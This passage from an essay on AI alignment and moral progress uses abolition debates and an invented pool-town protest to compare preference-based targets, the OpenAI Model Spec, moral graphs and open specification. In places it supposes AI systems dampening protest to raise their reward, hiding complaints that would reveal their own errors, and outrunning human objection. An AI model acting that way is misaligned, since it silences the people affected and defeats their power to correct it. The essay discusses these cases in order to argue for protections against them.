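Epistemic integrity is the limit that best separates the two movements. Under it, an AI must not increase the factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. The proslavery case depended heavily on such errors. Calhoun told the Senate that enslaved people received kinder care in sickness and old age than paupers in Europe, and Stephens said that nature had fitted Black people for slavery. He even said that the abolitionists' "conclusions are right if their premises are", meaning that equal rights would follow if the races were equal. Some of his listeners might have changed their minds about slavery if someone had corrected their beliefs about race.

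But a machine would have needed a reliable source of facts. Josiah Nott, a biologist of the time, argued that Black people were a separate and inferior creation. A machine that relied on scientists like him would have counted this false claim as knowledge, and so classified the abolitionists' view as mistaken. Kanwal and Tran recommend caution where reliable evidence is limited.

They also apply this limit only to facts, not to moral disagreement. It would not apply to a slaveholder who knew that Black people were as capable as he was but still thought his own comfort mattered more than their freedom.

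### Is the new judgement really the person's own?

Sharma and colleagues have come closest to running such a test at scale. They count a value judgement as distorted if it is not authentic to the person's own values. Transcripts rarely show those values, so they use software to find conversations with the *potential* for distortion, in which users hand moral judgements over to the AI. In some of these, Claude declared a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what the user cared about. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential for any of the distortions they studied.

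Software can detect when someone delegates a judgement without having to assess whether the judgement is right. Authenticity is harder to assess when values really change. When John Newton condemned the slave trade, he contradicted the values he had lived by as a slave trader, so a test that compared his judgement with those values would classify it as inauthentic. We could instead say that he had always held some deeper value incompatible with the trade, but that would bring back the assumption of a constant θ.

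### What philosophers count as progress

Philosophers who study moral progress have proposed their own standards. Some are procedural, for judging how people reach a new view, and others are substantive, for judging the view itself.

Philip Kitcher's standard is mainly procedural. In *Moral Progress* (2021), he describes progress as solving problems rather than approaching a final goal. The process begins when someone complains about how others treat them. A society should then ask what everyone affected would agree on if they discussed the complaint together, had the best available information and took each other's needs seriously. Kitcher knows that societies often ignore complaints or teach people not to make them.

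The positive-good defence fails this standard, because its supporters excluded enslaved people from the conversation. British abolition comes closer to meeting it, but white campaigners seldom asked enslaved people what they wanted. A machine could check who took part and perhaps what information they had. But without a moral view, it could not decide who was entitled to take part or how seriously each person should take the others' needs. A slaveholder would have rejected Kitcher's conversation, since he denied that the people he enslaved had a right to join it.

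Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer a more substantive standard in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). A major form of progress, in their account, is greater inclusiveness, such as recognising the equal standing of people whom an older morality left out. A machine could apply a simple version by counting the people who have basic legal rights. Abolition raised that number, and the positive-good defence was an argument for keeping it low. The count is easy because the designers have already accepted that including more people is better. But Buchanan and Powell also see progress in dropping moral rules that serve no good purpose, and a machine would need a way to identify those rules.

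Their explanation of why societies become less inclusive suggests a more neutral check. They argue that people tend to exclude outsiders when they perceive a threat of disease, violence or competition, and that propaganda can exploit this tendency by inventing threats. A machine could check a campaign's warnings against evidence, such as the clinic records in the case of the pool town rumour. Calhoun, for example, warned that ending slavery would drench the country in blood. After Nat Turner's rebellion, people had some reason to fear revolt, but slavery itself created that danger.

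Michele Moody-Adams argues in *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999) that people make progress by deepening their understanding of moral concepts they already have and changing their practices to match. The abolitionists' emblem fits this account well. Christians already believed in brotherhood, and the kneeling man asked them to see that it included him.

Proslavery ministers also claimed to be interpreting shared ideals. Daly argues that Northerners and Southerners "drew different practical conclusions from the same evangelical moral premises". Some ministers even argued that slavery was a form of free labour. A machine could confirm that both sides used the old concepts, but it would have to judge their argument to decide which side understood freedom more deeply.

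### What could a machine check?

| Check | British abolition | Positive-good defence | What the designers must decide first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could people hear critics and safely change their minds? | Mostly | Rarely after 1831 | Whose freedom to speak matters |
| Did inner conflict stay low? | Often not | Yes | Which preferences should give way |
| Did people approve afterwards? | Yes | Yes | When to ask, and whom |
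| Was the change small? | No | Probably not | The baseline |
| Did factual errors decrease? | Mostly | No | Whose evidence to trust |
| Did everyone affected take part? | Partly | No | Who is entitled to take part |
| Did the movement seek rights for more people? | Yes | No | That inclusion is an improvement |
| Did it build on older ideals? | Yes | Yes | Which interpretation is better |

The checks on open debate and factual error are the closest to ones a machine could run without first deciding whether slavery was wrong. They rely on records, such as undelivered letters and rejected petitions, and on claims that someone can verify. Their results also lean the right way in this case, although one pair of movements is too few to show that they usually would. A society can debate a question openly, get its facts right and still reach a cruel conclusion.

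Even the check on open debate depends on whose speech it covers. A machine that checked only whether white Southerners could speak freely might have found no problem until the 1830s, when they began to drive out dissenters and block abolitionist mail. If it had checked everyone's freedom to speak, it would have found the problem as far back as slavery went, because slaveholders could always punish the people they enslaved for objecting.

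## What could an AI aim at instead of preferences?

An AI could follow norms that people have agreed on for its job, act on the reasons behind people's preferences, or keep revising its values as society argues about them. Its designers could also forbid it to obstruct protest, whatever it aims at. Under any of these proposals, protest can do more than provide evidence about people's fixed hidden preferences (θ). Someone must still decide whose protest counts.

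### Norms for a job

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors, argues that preferences are useful evidence of what people care about but a poor target for an AI. People construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons. When someone's values really change, the new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones, so better information can't settle which set an AI should serve. The paper proposes that an AI should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards, according to the paper.

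Much current training already works somewhat like this. The people who rate a language model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than whether they would enjoy it themselves. The paper suggests holding a general-purpose assistant to the standard of a good assistant. It doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, and it leaves hard choices to her. It lets her values change without manipulating her, and it may refuse to help her harm others.

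In this scheme a protest challenges the terms of the agreement. Suppose software runs the gate of the town's swimming pool, and the agreed norm is to admit anyone the council's rules allow. The sit-in gives the town a reason to renegotiate the norm, and the software then follows the new one without having to determine whether the sit-in revealed an old value or created a new one. This also fits how protesters tend to see themselves. The farm workers are telling the council that its rule is unjust, and they aren't trying to help the software estimate their preferences.

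But the farm workers had no part in the original agreement. The paper responds that developers should be able to justify an AI's standards to each person affected "on grounds that none can reasonably reject", an idea from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. It also discusses giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. In the earlier example, each of 700 residents gains 1 from the ban and each farm worker loses 4. A machine that adds these up will keep the ban unless there are more than 175 workers. Under the strongest-objection rule, one worker is enough to end the ban, because she loses 4 from it and each resident would lose only 1 without it.

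The same rule would keep the ban if one resident hated sharing the water so much that lifting the ban would make him worse off by 5. Scanlon's requirement that objections be reasonable ought to exclude his objection, but the residents are already arguing about which objections are reasonable.

Where people have not agreed on anything, the paper suggests using the norms they *would* agree on. This could help people who were left out of the negotiation. But a machine that had already simulated the farm workers' demands might treat the sit-in as unnecessary. A simulation can also only contain what its makers know, so one built in 1970 would not have included the term "sexual harassment".

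According to the paper, free and fair agreement needs political institutions that include everyone. That condition is sensible, but protest movements are often demanding that inclusion.

Someone must also decide when a norm has changed. A machine that ran elections in Appenzell Innerrhoden and recognised only the decisions of the canton's voters would have kept turning women away for nineteen years after the national referendum, until the Federal Court intervened. If it had decided for itself that the norm had changed, it would have taken over the court's role. The decision is even harder for informal norms, because no vote or judgment shows when they change.

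### OpenAI's Model Spec

AI developers around the world have begun to publish standards of this kind, called "model specs", which describe how their models should behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance for writing them.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the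 developers.

OpenAI's revised Model Spec warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). This leaves moral change to people, which should reassure a protest movement. But most people can't amend the Spec, which Mowshowitz reports is still the only source of instructions at the highest level of authority. The revision also moved a rule about controlling side effects from that level to one that users can override. The change may make little practical difference, but OpenAI decided on it, and side effects often fall on people who aren't users.

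OpenAI does consult others. It compared a crowd's views with rankings from a model told to apply the Model Spec, and found that they mostly agreed. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes that it wants AI that more people can "help shape". Publishing the Spec also helps, because protesters can criticise a rule only if they know about it. Still, a tenant whose landlord uses a model to screen applicants can at most petition OpenAI to change the Spec, and the company can refuse.

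### Values as reasons

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that machines should represent why people hold their preferences. A list of preferences can show that a society once accepted slavery and later rejected it, but not that more general moral principles support the rejection, so the change looks as arbitrary as a change in fashion. They think plain-text instructions are little better, because an instruction such as "be helpful" doesn't specify how to apply it or what to do when it conflicts with another. They propose "thick models of value", which store values with their justifications and the links between them.

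Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that some of them had helped to develop earlier. It has three steps:

- A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Someone might begin with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, she may find that what she cares about is whether the girl can talk to mentors with more life experience. The method records this as her value.
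- Participants judge whether a person would become wiser by following one recorded value instead of another in that situation.
- These judgements link the values in a graph, and an algorithm finds the ones that participants consider wisest.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

Such a model treats a protest as an argument. Unlike a ranking of outcomes, the graph has a direction, so it can represent one value as an improvement on another. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a new value might be better because it corrects an error or omission in the old one, or because it explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority. The abolitionists' emblem could count as correcting an omission in the Christian ideal of brotherhood.

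However, the method is designed to look past slogans, because Edelman and colleagues worry that phrases such as "Abolish the Police" may express loyalty to a political group and hide what people value. That is often true, but a slogan can also contain a demand that is lost when an interviewer asks about the value behind it. Calhoun, who praised the care that enslaved people received, and an abolitionist might both have told an interviewer that they valued care for the weak. A model that recorded only this shared value would leave out their disagreement over whether one person may own another.

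The second step might separate them, but its result depends on who takes part. Suppose an interviewer asks everyone in the pool town whether a person becomes wiser by moving from "keep the pool orderly" to "treat everyone who works here as a neighbour". If 40 per cent of the 700 residents and all 300 farm workers say yes, support is 58 per cent. If the interviewer asks only the residents, support is 40 per cent, and the majority judges the change a mistake.

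The "full stack" in the title includes companies, markets and governments as well as AI systems. An AI that faithfully serves a company can still do harm if the company's goals are harmful. It can also act faster than people can object. Edelman and colleagues imagine an AI that gets permits for a construction project that displaces many people before they can respond democratically. They propose AI representatives that know their constituents' values, negotiate for them as quickly as that AI does and give reasons that people can check.

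Such representatives might stop the project in time. But they would argue from values that their constituents already hold, and a public dispute over the project might have changed those values. If machines settle every dispute before anyone hears of it, people will have fewer chances to persuade one another. A compulsory delay before construction would leave more time for protest. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, so nobody knows yet how well they would work in a real conflict.

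### Would constant retraining be enough?

A company could keep its target and retrain its models often. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that this only replaces an old snapshot of human values with "a fresher dead snapshot". If the pool's software learns residents' values every January and the sit-in takes place in February, the software will enforce the old values for eleven months. Monthly retraining would shorten the delay, but Spizzirri thinks the delay is only part of the problem.

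In this account, problems begin at "closure", when a specification stops responding to the process it governs. Spizzirri distinguishes four kinds of closure, and each could occur at the pool.

| Kind of closure | What stays fixed | At the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | The model's internal settings | The software learns nothing after installation. |
| Objective | What the system optimises | The software learns every day, but always how to raise residents' satisfaction. |
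| Conceptual | The categories it uses to interpret values | It can file complaints about noise or cost, but not about segregation. |
| Oversight | How people supervise it | The council approves its reports without reading them. |

Spizzirri counts a system as closed if both its objective and its concepts are fixed, however often its settings change. Russell's assistance game is closed in this sense. The machine is uncertain about which reward function people have, but not about whether a reward function is the right way to describe what they value. Carmita Wood's resignation illustrates the problem with fixed concepts, since more data on pay and hours would not have explained it.

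Spizzirri's alternative is "open specification", in which an AI would develop its values by dealing with people over time and facing the real consequences of its actions. It would take part in moral argument and could revise its own concepts. A protest might then change the AI much as it changes a bystander, which gives dissent a larger role than in either of the other proposals.

It gives the same role to every other kind of persuasion. In South Carolina in the 1830s, an open machine would have heard far more from proslavery ministers than from abolitionists. Spizzirri accepts that such a system's values could drift or that someone could manipulate the system, but argues that people could observe its development and intervene, as they do with children. The comparison has limits because a child doesn't talk to millions of people at once, and an AI that did could change the outcome of a moral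 argument.

One of Spizzirri's proposed signs of success is that the system settles on "genuinely moral structure". To check for this, observers would need to recognise moral progress, and the formal tests of legitimate change don't show them how. Spizzirri also concedes that the rules for monitoring an open system could themselves become closed. No one yet knows whether such a system can be built. Spizzirri thinks a fixed specification is often adequate for limited tools under close supervision, and a swimming pool gate is surely such a tool.

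### Limits that the machine may not weigh

Designers could also accept that any target will be imperfect and stop the machine from blocking corrections to it. They could forbid the machine to keep people from meeting, suppress what they say, or stop them from repealing a rule, including the rules that govern the machine. The machine would discard every plan that breaks one of these limits, then choose the remaining plan that best meets its objective. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* similarly describes norms as political constraints on what an assistant may do for its user.

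These limits address a problem that a better estimate of θ would not solve. In the five-period example, the machine that maximised real-time reward had perfect information about people's values, but when r was 5 it still dampened the protest, which raised its score from 30 to 46. A fixed limit would prevent this, leaving the machine with a score of 30.

A penalty inside the objective would be less reliable than a limit, because designers would have to know in advance how much a machine might gain from silencing people. A limit works without that knowledge. With r at 5, each additional period of dampening gains the machine 9 − 5 = 4, so a penalty of 5 per period would stop it. But if the old law were worth 100 per period by the old values, the gain would be 99 − 5 = 94 and the same penalty would fail.

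The protections for protest and repeal also depend on each other, so the machine must be unable to block either. A machine that maximises initial reward leaves the protest alone but never changes the law, so the total is −30 by the values people hold at the time. If people can repeal the old law from the second period, the total becomes 10 + 4 × 5 = 30. But protecting only repeal would backfire, because a machine that predicts it will lose a vote has an incentive to dampen the protest before the vote.

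A standard assistance-game machine may also tolerate protest, but only for what it can learn, so it tolerates less as it becomes more certain. Once it puts the odds at a million to one that a town accepts some practice, it expects to learn almost nothing from a march, and even a little disruption outweighs that benefit. A fixed limit doesn't weaken as the machine gains confidence. It also protects a march that changes onlookers' minds, an effect that a machine with a constant θ doesn't value.

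These limits also don't require an inaction baseline, unlike natural-shifts and constrained reward. A machine that sorted the mail in 1835 under a rule against suppressing speech would have had to send abolitionist literature on to the South. It would not have needed to forecast Southern opinion or take a view on slavery.

The rule is harder to apply to a social media feed, which has to put some posts below others. Designers could require the feed to rank posts about protests by the same criteria as all other posts. But a criterion that demoted every post containing a time and a place would meet that requirement and still severely hamper protest organisers, so someone would have to check the criteria's effects as well as their wording.

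Making a machine obey is also difficult. Spizzirri argues that a model trained on written principles learns which answers count as compliant, but may not understand what the principles mean. Where possible, it is safer not to give the machine the power to break them. Software that operates the pool gate can't hide posts about a sit-in without control of the town's message board.

### Are the limits just another fixed value?

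Protecting dissent requires one fixed value, that people should be able to object to a rule and reverse it. This commits designers to much less than a fixed θ does, because a fixed θ determines what the machine should do about the pool, while the limits ensure only that the town can keep arguing about it. The limits protect a march to keep the ban as fully as a march to lift it, so they don't guarantee progress.

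These rules are not neutral, though, because they exclude from the start Calhoun's refusal even to debate antislavery petitions. Designers must also decide whom the rules cover. A rule that protected the meetings of South Carolina's citizens in 1835 would have done nothing for the people those citizens enslaved.

It is also unclear whether people should be able to repeal the limits. If they can, one angry majority could end dissent for everyone after it. A permanent ban on repeal would let today's designers bind later generations, which is a form of value lock-in. One compromise would be to require two votes ten years apart. Swiss men reversed their decision on women's suffrage in twelve years, so a delay of about that length would give opponents a real chance to organise. But it would also make the farm workers wait ten years if the original limits had left them out. Designers could make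 the protections easier to extend than to narrow, but they would be assuming that wider inclusion is an improvement.

A defender of assistance games can answer that special limits are unnecessary. If people want the freedom to protest, that wish is part of θ, and a machine that learns θ will respect it. The machine might also find protections its designers overlooked. People may value the right to protest as insurance, since they can't know when they will need it, and a machine that learned this would protect unpopular marches too.

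People who support a right in general can still oppose someone else's use of it. Suppose each of the 700 residents values the farm workers' right to protest at 0.5 but loses 1 from the disruption, while each of the 300 workers gains 1 from protesting. The residents' total is −350 and the workers' is +300, which sum to −50. A machine that only added up these preferences would ban the sit-in, even though everyone in town places some value on the right to hold it.

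A mistake about this preference is also unusually hard to correct. Harriet can complain if a machine wrongly concludes that she likes paperclips. But if the machine wrongly concludes that a town doesn't care about protest and starts hiding complaints, it removes the evidence that would have shown its mistake, and the lack of complaints will look like contentment.

The assistance game already fixes the machine's commitment to serving people's preferences. Russell builds this in as the first principle rather than leaving the machine to infer it from people's behaviour. Designers could build in minimum protection for dissent in the same way and let the machine learn the rest. It might learn that people in the pool town want marches to keep clear of the hospital entrance, but nothing it learned could lead it to stop the farm workers from marching.
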